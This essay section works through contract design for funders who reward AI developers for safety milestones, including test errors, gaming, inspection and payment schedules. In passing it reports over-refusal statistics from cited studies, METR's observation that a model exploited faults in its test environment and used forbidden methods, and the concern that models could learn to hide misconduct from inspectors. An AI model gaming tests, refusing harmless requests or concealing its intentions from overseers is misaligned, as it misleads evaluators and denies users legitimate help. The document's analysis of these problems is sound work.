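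Few data exist for setting γ between two kinds of safety, but some evidence suggests that a model's performance on one measure poorly predicts its performance on another. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 open-weight models, using four sets of prompts and more than 7 million responses. They found almost no correlation between how often a model refused harmless prompts and how often it complied with harmful ones (r = −0.032). On one set of prompts, Airavata, an Indian model, refused 40.7 per cent of harmless prompts and still gave unsafe answers to 11.7 per cent of harmful ones. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the figures were 0.8 and 0.16 per cent.

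Averages also hid gaps in protection. In a different prompt set, Airavata gave unsafe answers to 8.99 per cent of the prompts attacking people with mental disabilities, the highest rate for any group in any model. A milestone based on the average could therefore reward a model that protects some groups badly. But Al Hasan and Biswas compared finished models from different developers, so their results don't show what one developer would neglect if it had $160 million to gain. Their two AI judges also disagreed substantially about which answers were harmful.

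#### The case for weak incentives

Holmstrom and Milgrom's most extreme result concerns a builder renovating a house. The owner can check whether the work is finished on time but can't measure attention to detail, without which the job is worthless. The best contract pays a fixed wage with no bonus for finishing on time, even if the builder doesn't mind risk, because any bonus would lead the builder to put all their time into finishing on schedule and none into detail. In an AI contract, the equivalent of a fixed wage is a grant for staff and computing.

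The result depends on the builder being willing to do some careful work without a bonus and finding the two tasks completely interchangeable. Safety work at an AI company may not meet the second condition. Experts on biological weapons can't easily do the work of engineers who reduce factual errors, so γ could be small for that pair of hazards. It would be larger for two hazards that the same people handle with the same training runs. The funder can ask the independent engineers who estimate the milestone's cost which staff it would need and what those staff would otherwise be doing.

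### Gates and weighted scores

Strong incentives can work when the funder can also check the other parts of the job. Home renovation contracts rarely pay for finishing on time, but contracts for commercial buildings often do. Holmstrom and Milgrom attribute this difference to commercial buyers' greater ability to specify and monitor quality. Similarly, factories that pay workers by the piece often inspect the pieces carefully. In a milestone contract, a gate on usefulness serves the same purpose, letting the funder offer a large reward for safety without paying for a useless model.

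Paying the reward only if usefulness work is maintained raises the minimum the funder must offer. In the first example, a reward of $160 million bought 4 units of safety work but reduced usefulness work from 10 units to 8. If the funder pays only when usefulness work stays at 10 units, it must offer $180 million to get the same safety work.

A *weighted score* is another way to protect usefulness. The funder adds the safety and usefulness results, giving usefulness less weight, and the developer's chance of the reward rises with the total. To get 4 units of safety work and 10 of usefulness, the funder has to count each unit of usefulness about a fifth as much as a unit of safety.

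| Contract | Reward | Safety work | Usefulness work | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety test alone | $160 million | 4 | 8 | $32 million |
| Safety test with a gate | $180 million | 4 | 10 | $36 million |
| Weighted score | $180 million | 4 | 10 | $56 million |

The weighted score costs $20 million more than the gate on average, because it also rewards usefulness that customers already pay for.

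A combined score can also let a very unhelpful model pass. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) rates models with an F1 score, which combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of its refusals that were justified. On a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, a model that refuses everything scores 0.67, the same as a model that refuses half of the harmful requests and none of the harmless ones. A model that refuses every harmful request and half of the harmless ones scores 0.8. A funder who uses a single score should still set a separate limit on needless refusals.

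#### Where to set the gate

In the example, a gate at 8 units of usefulness doesn't raise the reward, because the developer would do that much anyway. Each unit above 8 adds $10 million to the reward. A gate at 12 units, which is more than the developer did before the contract, requires a reward of $200 million. The funder has little reason to set the gate above the level the developer would reach without the contract, unless it wants to pay for better products as well as safer ones.

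That level may change before the contract ends. If the gate requires the new model to match the one the developer had at signing, a model that passes two years later may be too far behind its rivals to sell. Rehse, Valet and Walter suggest measuring performance with public comparisons such as Chatbot Arena, where people judge two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. A fixed place in the resulting ranking gets harder to hold as rivals improve, so a developer would want a larger reward to accept that risk. A compromise is to state the gate as a set of scores that rises each year by an amount agreed at signing.

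### Paying only if every test passes

When the funder can test several kinds of safety, it can pay only if the model passes all the tests. *Adverse Specialization* (MacDonald and Marx, 2001) studies a principal who needs several activities done together and an agent who would rather concentrate on one. It finds that the best contract gives large rewards only for success in several activities, so that progress on one makes the others more worthwhile to the agent.

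Suppose a developer can spend $30 million on accuracy and another $30 million on misuse resistance. Each programme raises the chance of passing its own test from 0.2 to 0.8. With separate rewards, the funder must offer $50 million for each test, for a total of $100 million, and expects to pay $80 million. A single reward for passing both must also be $100 million, but the expected payment is only $64 million, because the developer is much less likely to pass both tests by luck than one.

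The developer also has a reason to do both programmes. Accuracy work raises its chance of earning the joint reward from 4 to 16 per cent on its own, and from 16 to 64 per cent if the developer has also done the misuse work.

Adding tests makes the joint reward larger, though the average payment stays relatively low. If the developer needs four such programmes to pass four tests, the joint reward must be $294 million, compared with a total of $200 million for four separate rewards. The expected payment is about $120 million instead of $160 million. The developer has only a 41 per cent chance of recovering its $120 million in costs, which may be too risky for a small team. Each added test also creates another chance for an error to deny the developer a reward it has earned.

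A joint reward can also fail suddenly. In the two-test example, if each programme turns out to cost $31 million, a $100 million joint reward is no longer enough, and the developer will drop both. With separate rewards, if only one programme becomes more expensive, the reward for the other is still enough to pay for it. *Multitask principal-agent problems* (Bond and Gomes, 2009) also finds that the best contracts for several tasks are generally fragile to small changes in conditions. The funder should therefore set a joint reward somewhat above the calculated minimum.

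If testing is expensive, the funder can announce both tests and draw one at random after the developer has submitted its model. A $100 million reward is again enough to get both programmes done. The expected payment is $80 million. This is $16 million more than with the joint reward, so the draw saves money only if the second test would cost more than that. The draw is less risky for the developer than the joint reward, because the chance of being paid is 80 per cent instead of 64. It is riskier than two separate rewards, because a developer that passes only one test receives nothing if the funder draws the other.

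### Work that nobody can test

None of these contracts protects work that has no usable test. The funder can reduce the reward, as in the accuracy example, or pay for that work separately. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that an employer should give the easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and the rest to another. A funder could likewise offer an AI company a large reward for accuracy and give an independent team a grant to study misuse.

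This division works only if the independent team can do the work and doesn't hire from the company's misuse group. Outsiders can study how people misuse AI, but they may not be able to monitor a company's users or change its unreleased models. For work that only the company can do, the funder could pay part of the cost in advance and check which staff are assigned to it. If the funder can't check the staffing, it should offer a smaller reward for accuracy and accept slower progress.

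## Adjusting the reward for faulty tests and gaming

The calculations so far assume that a model passes the test if and only if it has reached the milestone. In practice, a model can pass without having reached the milestone (a *false pass*) or fail despite having reached it (a *false fail*). Either error means the funder must offer a larger reward to get the same work.

### What test errors add to the reward

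Let α be the chance that a model that falls short passes anyway, and β the chance that a model that reaches the milestone fails. A developer whose chance of reaching the milestone is p then collects the reward with probability p(1 − β) + (1 − p)α. Raising p from p₀ to p₁ adds (p₁ − p₀)(1 − α − β) to that probability, so the effort condition becomes

R ≥ c / [(p₁ − p₀)(1 − α − β)].

In the running example, the minimum reward for $60 million of work is $150 million. With a false-pass rate of 5 per cent and a false-fail rate of 15 per cent, it rises to $187.5 million. If the two rates add up to 100 per cent, the model is equally likely to pass whether or not it meets the milestone, so no reward is large enough to motivate the work.

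The two errors have the same effect on the reward but not on the expected payment, which in this example is $90 million plus αR. If the test's only error is failing good models, the developer wins a larger sum less often, and the average stays at $90 million. At the rates above, the expected payment is $99 million. If the rates are swapped, so that 15 per cent of inadequate models pass and 5 per cent of good ones fail, the reward stays at $187.5 million but the expected payment rises to $118 million. A government with many contracts should therefore work on reducing false passes first. A foundation that must set aside the whole reward gains equally from reducing either error. False fails still matter to a small team, which may not survive losing a reward it has earned.

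A better test is worth buying if it costs less than it saves in expected payment. Suppose a chatbot that reaches the milestone gets 4 per cent of all possible questions wrong, one that falls short gets 6 per cent wrong, and the pass mark is 5 per cent wrong.

| Questions in the test | False passes | False fails | Smallest reward | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 34% | 18% | $313 million | $197 million |
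| 1,000 | 10% | 5% | $176 million | $108 million |
| 5,000 | 0.1% | under 0.1% | $150 million | $90 million |

With a 200-question test, a contract for a milestone worth $600 million isn't worth offering once the funder counts the cost of public money. Going from 1,000 questions to 5,000 saves about $18 million on average. The 4,000 extra questions would cost only $2 million, even at $500 each to write and check. *Delegated Classification* found the same pattern in data on image classifiers, where larger test sets reduced the payment a client had to offer, though it stayed above the cost of the work.

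### Setting the pass mark

The funder can also trade one error for the other by moving the pass mark. With 1,000 questions, the choices look like this:

| Wrong answers allowed | False passes | False fails | Smallest reward | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.3% | 46% | $278 million | $91 million |
| 45 | 2% | 19% | $190 million | $94 million |
| 50 | 10% | 5% | $176 million | $108 million |
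| 55 | 28% | 1% | $211 million | $149 million |

The reward is smallest when the funder allows up to 49 wrong answers. Each number of wrong answers up to 49 is more likely from a model that reached the milestone than from one that fell short, and each higher number is less likely. Statisticians call a rule that accepts results on this basis a likelihood-ratio test. *Delegated Classification* proves that when the developer has two levels of effort, the contract with the smallest reward pays out on exactly the results that such a test accepts.

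*Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts* (Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen, 2024) extends this to several levels of effort and to a buyer who knows only an upper limit on the seller's costs. The buyer pays for text from a firm's best language model but can't see whether the firm used a cheaper one, so the payment depends on an automatic, unreliable quality score. The contract with the smallest maximum payment uses the test that minimises α + β, and that payment is b / (1 − α − β), where b is the upper limit on the extra cost. This is the condition above for a developer that always succeeds if it does the work and never succeeds otherwise. The contract with the smallest average payment instead minimises α / (1 − β), which favours a stricter pass mark.

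In an experiment with three sizes of one company's model, scored from 1 to 10 by another model, the contract with the lowest average payment paid $4.19 per million tokens on average and $10.60 at most. The contract with the lowest maximum payment paid $4.73 on average and $6.16 at most. Saig and colleagues also compared two sets of programming problems and found that the easier set required larger payments, because the cheap and expensive models did almost equally well on it. A funder should therefore choose the test where the safety work makes the most difference to the pass rate, which may not be the hardest test.

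For the chatbot, 45 wrong answers is a reasonable mark for a funder who can afford the extra reward, since moving there from 50 lowers the expected payment by about as much as it raises the reward. But the funder has to raise the reward when it tightens the mark. If it keeps the reward at $180 million, the developer will stop doing the extra work. In *Delegated Classification*, clients who underestimated how good a model the seller could build got slightly worse models, but those who overestimated it even a little got very bad ones, because the seller gave up on the target and did as little as possible.

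A strict mark can also keep good developers from entering. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) models a regulator that sets the standard of evidence for new products and companies that know roughly how good their own products are. Raising the standard deters companies with ineffective products, but it also deters some with effective ones, especially where the revenue is small, as with drugs for rare diseases. The paper counts a good product that nobody submits as an error, like a wrongful rejection, and a funder should count good developers who never sign in the same way.

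### How faulty current tests are

Adding questions removes the effect of luck but not of bad questions, which are common in widely used AI tests. SWE-Bench Pro, for example, tests models on making changes to real software. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30 per cent of its 731 public tasks are broken. An automated review flagged 27.4 per cent of the tasks, and experienced engineers flagged 34.1 per cent. Some tasks rejected working solutions because the solutions lacked details that the instructions never mentioned. Others checked too little and accepted incomplete solutions. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a separate audit of the whole set, found that 15 to 24 per cent of the tasks were unsolvable.

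The share of broken tasks is not itself α or β. The funder could compensate by lowering the pass mark if every broken task rejected good work, but the best model passed 80.3 per cent of the tasks. On OpenAI's estimate, it must therefore have passed at least a third of the broken ones, whether through lax checks, lucky guesses or solutions it had seen before. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the software's change history.

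In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended this test as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified because the older test was "increasingly contaminated", meaning that models had been trained on its public tasks. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation five months later. A two-year milestone contract tied to either test would have outlasted the test's usefulness, so the contract needs a procedure for replacing the test without renegotiating the reward.

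*Safetywashing* (2024), by Ren and colleagues, found that scores on around half of AI safety benchmarks rose with models' general capability. A developer can pass such a test just by building its next model, so the funder would mostly be paying for progress that would have happened anyway.

In a later study, *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on four safety tests for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks using software tools. In one test, R-Judge, models read records of agents' actions and decide which are unsafe. How closely the results tracked general capability depended on the scoring method. The official score had a correlation of 0.76 with a general-knowledge test, but the share of safe records that a model correctly recognised had a correlation of only 0.16. A program that called every record unsafe would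 have beaten five of 21 real models on the official score. To avoid paying for general capability or for indiscriminate flagging, a funder needs to examine the scoring formula as well as the questions.

Wang and colleagues also found that three of the tests ranked the same 18 models differently, so rewarding a pass on one doesn't ensure good results on the others. An apparent trade-off between two of the tests among the first seven models disappeared when the researchers added the other 11, which suggests that a handful of models is too few for setting a pass mark. They ran each model only once per test. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks and recommends probabilistic measures and a clearer account of what each test can't measure. The funder of a milestone contract should therefore have estimates of α and β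 before it fixes the reward.

### When a developer will game the test

Models sometimes cheat without anyone telling them to. In June 2026, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes half the time. The model often exploited faults in the test environment or used methods that the task ruled out. Counting those attempts as failures gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these figures robust. If a milestone had depended on this test, the payment would have depended on an unwritten rule for scoring those attempts. The contract should count cheating as failure whether or not the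 developer intended it.

Developers can also game a test deliberately, by spending money on the score instead of on safety. Let d be the increase in the chance of payment that gaming brings, and g its cost, including the legal and reputational risk. Gaming pays when

dR > g.

Suppose the developer in the running example has finished its safety work and knows that its model falls short, with only a 5 per cent chance of passing the test. If spending $20 million on gaming the test raised that chance to 55 per cent, gaming would pay at any reward above $40 million. At a reward of $187.5 million, it would raise the expected payment by about $94 million, before subtracting the $20 million cost. The temptation is greatest after the work has failed, because the developer has already spent the $60 million and can recover it only through the reward.

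So a funder who offers a larger reward to make up for a poor test also increases the gain from gaming it. Spending the money on a better test instead reduces α and β and can also make gaming harder.

A large reward also attracts teams that know they won't reach the milestone. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with drug trials. A trial costs $10 million, and 5 per cent of ineffective drugs pass it. If approval is worth $100 million, a company that tests an ineffective drug loses $5 million on average. If approval is worth $1 billion, it gains $40 million. With 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, and 80 per cent of effective drugs passing, 56 per cent of the approved drugs would be ineffective. Cutting the false-pass rate to 0.5 per cent would again deter companies with ineffective drugs.

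Bates and colleagues conclude that a company with an ineffective product should never expect to earn more than it costs to enter. In a milestone contract, the refundable deposit can serve as that cost. It has to be at least αR, the false-pass rate times the reward, which is $9.4 million for a 5 per cent rate and a $187.5 million reward. If the reward doubles, the deposit must double or the false-pass rate must halve.

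### Inspection, forfeiture and delayed payment

The funder can make gaming less attractive by inspecting models that pass and cancelling the reward if it finds gaming. Let q be the developer's chance of passing without gaming, and x the chance that gaming comes to light before the developer has the money. Gaming then brings in (q + d)(1 − x)R − g on average, compared with qR for taking the test honestly. It doesn't pay if

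x ≥ (dR − g) / [(q + d)R].

For the developer whose model fell short, q is 0.05, d is 0.5 and g is $20 million. A reward of $40 million needs no inspection. The chance of exposure must be at least 55 per cent for a reward of $100 million, 72 per cent for $187.5 million, and 82 per cent for $400 million.

Few developers will pass, and an inspection costs far less than the reward, so the funder can afford to inspect every winner. But inspectors will miss some gaming. If they find it 60 per cent of the time, a $187.5 million reward still makes gaming too tempting unless the funder delays payment and everyday use of the model exposes at least 29 per cent of the gaming they missed. For a $400 million reward, that share rises to 55 per cent. A larger reward therefore requires a longer delay as well as closer inspection.

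At the 10 per cent discount rate used earlier, a reward of $187.5 million has to rise to $227 million if the developer waits two years for it. If two years of use would expose two-thirds of the gaming that inspectors miss, the funder can pay half at once and hold back the rest for two years, and the reward rises only to about $205 million. Inspectors may also wrongly accuse honest developers of gaming. Each resulting forfeiture is another false fail, and the funder should include it in β when setting the reward.

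#### Choosing payment and inspection together

Fallah and Jordan (2023), in *Contract Design With Safety Inspections*, find what looks like the opposite, that the more the funder pays, the less it needs to inspect. In their model, a company chooses how much effort to put into a product and, separately, whether to take a costly safety step. The funder pays the company a share of the value it produces and inspects it with some probability. An inspection shows only whether the company took the safety step. The company loses its payment if an inspection finds that it skipped the step, or if the product causes harm.

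A simplified version has a single level of effort. Let T be the expected payment, κ the cost of the safety step, a the chance that skipping it causes visible harm, and b the chance of inspection. The company takes the step if

T − κ ≥ (1 − b)(1 − a)T.

Consider a step that costs the company $30 million, where skipping it creates a 10 per cent chance of harm. If the expected payment is $100 million, the company needs to face a 22 per cent chance of inspection before the step is worth taking. At $150 million, an 11 per cent chance is enough, and at $300 million the company takes the step without any inspection.

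The two results differ because the developer is making a different decision in each. Skipping the safety step saves it $30 million regardless of the reward, but puts more money at risk when the reward is larger. Gaming a test has a fixed cost, so a larger reward makes it more profitable. The same large reward can therefore discourage a developer from skimping at the start and tempt it to cheat at the end if the work has failed.

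In Fallah and Jordan's model, the best contract raises the payment until another dollar of payment would save less than a dollar in inspection costs. Inspection is usually cheaper than a larger payment. For example, if each inspection costs $5 million, raising the expected payment from $100 million to $150 million would save only about $0.6 million in inspections. If skipping the safety step causes harm rarely enough, no share of the value will persuade the company to take the step without inspection. When the step becomes more expensive, the payment should rise, but the best level of inspection can go up or down.

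Companies can take advantage of such a scheme by making themselves hard to inspect. In a case study with a limited number of inspectors and companies that differed only in the cost of inspecting them, the best plan left many of the expensive ones uninspected. A milestone contract should therefore require the developer to give inspectors access to the model and its training records, and treat a refusal as a failure.

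### Who runs the test and who sees the questions

Neither party to the contract should run the test, because the developer gains $187.5 million from a pass and the funder saves the same amount from a fail. In *Using Market Design to Improve Red Teaming of Generative AI Models* (April 2024), Rehse, Valet and Walter, who later proposed safety rewards, called for independent testing of the most powerful models. In red teaming, testers try to make a model misbehave. An independent organiser would recruit the testers and pay them more for finding harmful and novel misbehaviour, and separate validators would judge whether each finding counted. Without separate validators, testers paid for failures could increase the false-fail rate by reporting trivial ones.

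Rehse and colleagues note that testers can never rule out misbehaviour, so they suggest measuring how much effort it takes to make a model misbehave. A milestone contract would then have to fix the testers' budget and skills in advance, because a model that withstands $100,000 of testing might not withstand $1 million. They also propose that the developer pay for the testing, as companies pay for financial audits. That is reasonable if the funder chooses who organises the testing and the fee doesn't depend on the result. If the developer chose, organisers would have a reason to be lenient to win its business.

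Independence also depends on what the tester may publish. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI to approve its report. METR says it changed no conclusions because of this requirement, but that OpenAI could have blocked any that relied on non-public information. It also says the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight. For a milestone payment, the tester should report the result directly to the funder, and the developer should be able to remove trade secrets from the published version only.

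Hidden questions protect against training on the test, but they become less useful with each attempt. An attempt can teach the developer something about the questions, and it gives a poor model another chance to pass by luck. If the false-pass rate is 5 per cent and errors are independent, a poor model has a 23 per cent chance of passing at least once in five attempts. The funder should limit the number of attempts and draw new questions for each. The tester can run the same older models on the new and previous sets to check that they are equally hard.

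Keeping a test secret also makes its mistakes harder to find. Outsiders could spot the faults in SWE-Bench Pro because its tasks were public. For a hidden test, the funder can have independent experts check the questions before anyone signs the contract, and can publish each set of questions after retiring it. If broken questions turn out to have decided a result, the developer should get a free retest on a new set.

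Even a well-maintained test may reward a model for hiding its faults. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misconduct was easy to see, and said that seeing much less misconduct in future models could be worrying, because the models might have learned to avoid detection. It praised OpenAI for not training the model on its written reasoning, which can teach a model to conceal its intentions. A contract that pays for fewer observed incidents should therefore forbid training against the signals that inspectors rely on.

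## Dividing the money across milestones, winners and years

The chance to earn later rewards already gives a developer a reason to pass the early tests. A funder who sets each reward as if its milestone stood alone will therefore pay too much. The funder also has to decide whether to pay early or late, how many developers to pay, and what to do when costs change during the contract.

### Pricing the last milestone first

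Suppose a project has three stages, each ending in a test, and stops at the first failure. The work costs the developer $20 million in the first stage, $40 million in the second and $60 million in the third. The developer passes each test with probability 0.5 if it does the work for that stage and 0.2 if it doesn't.

Applying the effort condition to each stage separately means dividing each stage's cost by 0.3, which gives rewards of $67 million, $133 million and $200 million. The developer earns them with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, so the expected payment is $92 million.

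*Backward induction* starts with the last decision and works back to the first. Nothing follows the third stage, so its reward must still be $200 million. A developer that reaches it can expect to gain $40 million (half of $200 million, minus the $60 million cost). Passing the second test is therefore worth $40 million before the funder adds any reward, and it needs to be worth $133 million in total, so a reward of $93 million is enough. The second stage is worth about $27 million to a developer that enters it, which reduces the first reward from $67 million to $40 million. The expected payment falls to $68 million.

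In general, let Vₖ be what the developer expects to gain from stage k onwards, with nothing after the last stage. Then

Rₖ = cₖ / (p₁ − p₀) − Vₖ₊₁ and Vₖ = p₁(Rₖ + Vₖ₊₁) − cₖ.

If the first formula gives a negative number, the stage needs no reward of its own.

The work costs $55 million on average under either method, because the developer often fails before the expensive stages. With separate prices, the developer also keeps a rent at every stage, and these rents total $37 million. With backward induction, it keeps only the first stage's rent of $13 million. The later stages still pay rents, but the prospect of earning them now motivates the earlier work.

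The funder could also put all the money into a single prize for passing the third test. The prize would have to be $547 million. The developer has a one in eight chance of winning it, so the expected payment is again $68 million.

| Schedule | Rewards | Expected payment | Most the funder could owe | Most the developer could lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each stage priced separately | $67m, $133m, $200m | $92m | $400m | $20m |
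| Priced backwards | $40m, $93m, $200m | $68m | $333m | $20m |
| One final prize | $547m | $68m | $547m | $120m |

### Paying early or paying late

Green and Taylor (2016), in *Breakthroughs, Deadlines, and Self-Reported Progress*, point out that all payments can wait until the end without loss if both sides are equally patient and care only about their average payoffs. Few funders and developers meet those conditions.

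A developer that dislikes risk will prefer to be paid in stages. With a single final prize, it gets nothing seven times out of eight, and it loses $120 million if it fails the last test. Under the staged schedule it never loses more than $20 million. It also needs only $20 million of its own money, because the first reward covers the second stage and the second reward more than covers the third. A university team might be able to raise that much, but not the $120 million needed to reach a single final prize.

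Whether staged rewards or a single final prize costs the funder less depends on the funder's cost of capital and the developer's. Suppose each stage takes a year, the developer pays for the work at the start of the year, and it discounts the future at 10 per cent. The staged rewards then rise to $47 million, $107 million and $220 million, and the final prize to $681 million. For a government that discounts at 3 per cent, the expected cost in today's money is $73 million for the staged rewards and $78 million for the final prize. For a foundation whose investments grow by 20 per cent a year, it is $54 million and $49 million. Paying late helps the foundation but not the government, which is consistent with the reader's objection to Delaney's argument.

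A funder who sets the whole sum aside also gives up the higher returns that money could have earned elsewhere. If the reserve earns six percentage points a year less than the funder's other investments, and the funder releases it as soon as the project fails, the lost returns average $57 million for the final prize and $32 million for the staged rewards.

How to divide the money also depends on the value of a partly finished project. In the ZEW proposal, each milestone brings "access to a model with a certain level of safety", so the public gains something even if the developer goes no further. Staged payments let the funder demand that model in return for the money, whereas a developer that fails to win a final prize can keep everything it learned. But if a partial result is useless, a funder may find it hard to defend having paid $133 million for two stages of a project that failed at the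 third.

The final prize is more likely to keep a developer working after a surprise late in the project. If the third stage costs $70 million instead of $60 million, a developer on the staged schedule will stop work, because it would need a reward of $233 million for that stage. A developer pursuing the $547 million prize would continue even if the third stage cost $160 million. A funder who pays in stages should therefore set the later rewards somewhat above their calculated minimums.

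### When the developer disagrees about its chances

These calculations assume that the developer and the funder agree on the chances of success. Suppose the funder correctly estimates that the developer has a 50 per cent chance of passing the third test if it does the work, but the developer believes the chance is higher or lower.

| Developer's estimate | Staged rewards | Expected payment | Final prize | Expected payment |
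|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $40m, $103m, $150m | $65m | $456m | $57m |
| 50% | $40m, $93m, $200m | $68m | $547m | $68m |
| 40% | $40m, $73m, $300m | $76m | $683m | $85m |

An optimistic developer overvalues a distant prize, so the funder saves by paying late. With a pessimistic one, the funder saves by paying early.

*Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (Yılmaz, Villin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result in simulations. It also calculates the cheapest payments backwards from the last step, using the agent's own beliefs to predict its actions. In small, randomly generated three-step problems, an agent with mistaken beliefs had to be promised more than a well-informed one but received less on average, because it overestimated its chance of reaching the outcomes that paid well. In the table, moving an optimistic developer from staged rewards to a final prize likewise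 raises the total promised from $293 million to $456 million but lowers the expected payment.

Yılmaz and colleagues assume that the principal knows the true chances and can see what the agent does. An AI developer probably knows its chances better than the funder does, so what looks like optimism may be good information. Yılmaz and colleagues also find that small errors in estimating the agent's beliefs can change the payments noticeably. Relying on optimism is also risky because the saving comes out of the developer's profit, and a team that has lost money on one programme is unlikely to enter the next.

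### When nobody can verify the early progress

A funder can pay for a milestone only if it can test whether the developer has reached it. An early research result, such as a promising new training method, may be impossible to certify. Green and Taylor study a project that needs two breakthroughs, where only the developer knows whether it has made the first. The funder pays the running costs, and the developer can secretly divert that money to its own projects. This arrangement resembles a programme that mixes advance funding with a reward.

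Green and Taylor start with a project that needs a single breakthrough. The best contract has a deadline and a reward that falls steadily until then. Suppose the project costs $4 million a month, would take a year on average, and is worth $400 million, and that the developer gains a dollar from every dollar it diverts. By their formulas, the deadline should be about two years away, and the reward should fall by $4 million a month, from $144 million at the start to $48 million at the deadline. If the reward didn't fall, the developer could divert the money for a while and still hope to collect the full reward later. The argument is weaker for a pure reward, where the developer pays its own costs. They note that a developer that can't succeed without working wouldn't need a deadline.

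A single deadline works badly when the project needs two breakthroughs. In this example, a developer that has made one breakthrough with three months left has a 22 per cent chance of making the other in time. A developer that has made neither has a less than 3 per cent chance of making both, so it will stop working and divert the money. The funder can't solve this by cancelling projects that report no progress, because developers that had made none would then report progress too.

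Green and Taylor's solution is a soft deadline at which the developer has to say whether it has made the first breakthrough. If it says yes, it gets a short, fixed time to finish. If it says no, it can keep working, but the funder may cancel the project at random until it reports progress. A developer without a breakthrough has nothing to gain from lying, because it is unlikely to finish in the short time it would get. One that has made the breakthrough prefers the short deadline to the risk of cancellation. The funder can therefore use reports that nobody can check, as long as it attaches the right consequences to them.

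More stages are not always better. *Split project* gives the example of a biotech firm that can seek a complete treatment in one step, or first identify a key compound and then improve the formula. Two steps let the firm check progress halfway but require two breakthroughs. Dividing a project too finely can also make it rigid and slow.

The order of the stages also matters. Green and Taylor find that, for a fixed total expected cost, the funder gains if the first stage is moderately harder than the second, because their contract allows more time for the first. In the three-stage example, putting the $60 million stage first and the $20 million stage last would change the total expected cost, because the developer would do the most expensive work before learning whether it could pass any test. The expected payment would rise from $68 million to $125 million. If the order can be chosen, cheap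 tests of whether an approach works should come first.

### Research first, development later

Rewards that rise with each milestone suit work that gets harder. But safety research may begin with an uncertain search and end with routine engineering. *Contracting for Experimentation with Private Findings* (2026) finds that the best contract for such a project pays higher bonuses for success during research, then a low, constant bonus during development.

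Suppose a month's work costs $5 million and has a 10 per cent chance of success if the approach is sound. A developer that knows the approach is sound will work for a bonus of $50 million. One that thinks it has a 50 per cent chance of being sound needs at least $100 million. Once the research stage is over, the funder can cut the bonus to $50 million, which only a developer that has found a sound approach will accept. The funder sets no deadline after that, because each further month of work is worth more than it costs.

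Incentives can also need to be weaker in the last steps, when rushing could undo the project's progress. In *Optimal Project Management* (2026), the person running a project can choose to work faster at greater risk. When the project is nearly finished, the extra speed isn't worth the risk of a breakdown, so the best contract reduces the reward for progress and penalises breakdowns. A funder who can't impose fines could hold back part of the second reward until the third stage ends, and cancel it if the developer causes a serious incident, such as releasing an unsafe model.

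### One winner or several

Developers can also compete for a milestone, and the funder then has to decide how many to pay. If the developers are equally fast, the expected payment is the same however many the funder pays, as in the earlier comparison of races.

That changes if one developer is so far ahead that it will always finish first when it passes, because the others can then finish first only if it fails. In the table, three developers each spend $60 million to raise their chance of passing from 0.2 to 0.6. If they were equally fast, the funder would expect to pay $270 million in every case.

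| Who is paid | Reward each, equal developers | Reward each, one clear leader | Expected payment with a leader | Most the funder could owe with a leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first to pass | $288m | $536m | $501m | $536m |
| The first two | $170m | $183m | $290m | $366m |
| Everyone who passes | $150m | $150m | $270m | $450m |

Adding a second prize is a far less expensive way to keep trailing competitors working than increasing the first prize. A series of milestones like the one Rehse, Valet and Walter propose is likely to need a second prize, because the winner of each milestone starts the next with a lead.

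The value of a second success depends on the milestone. When the winner must publish its technique, others can adopt it, so a second discovery adds little. But a company that makes its own chatbot safer protects only the people who use that chatbot, so the funder has good reason to pay every company that passes. A second pass is also useful in case the first turns out to be a false pass.

### Intermediate prizes and shared results

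Delaney suggests intermediate prizes for partial results, and even for promising failures, on condition that the winners share what they found. Other teams then don't have to repeat the work.

Suppose three teams compete on a project with only the first two stages of the earlier example, which cost $20 million and $40 million, and the first team to pass the second test wins a final prize. If the teams keep their results secret, each must pass the first test itself. If the first team to pass that test has to publish its results, all three can go on to the second stage.

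| Rule | Intermediate prize | Final prize | Chance that someone finishes | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results stay secret | None | $277m | 58% | $160m |
| First to pass the first test must publish | $103m | $229m | 77% | $265m |

Sharing makes success much more likely, because a team that fails the first test can build on another team's result. But it also tempts each team to wait for someone else to do the early work, so the funder needs a large intermediate prize to keep all three working on it. *Informative Milestones in Experimentation* (Wolf, 2018) cites a study by Moroni that finds similar free-riding when several agents work on a project in stages. In the three-team example, the publication rule is worth having only if the milestone is worth more than $560 million. The rule would be more worthwhile if the early work were cheap or the published result were useful outside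 the programme.

### Making the promise believable

A developer spends its money first and receives the reward later, so it has to believe that the funder will pay. Suppose the developer in the three-stage example thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the funder will never make the last payment, perhaps because the government changes. The final prize then has to rise from $547 million to $683 million to keep the developer working. If the funder does pay, the developer's doubt adds $17 million to the funder's average cost. With staged rewards, only the third has to rise, from $200 million to $250 million, which adds $6 million on average.

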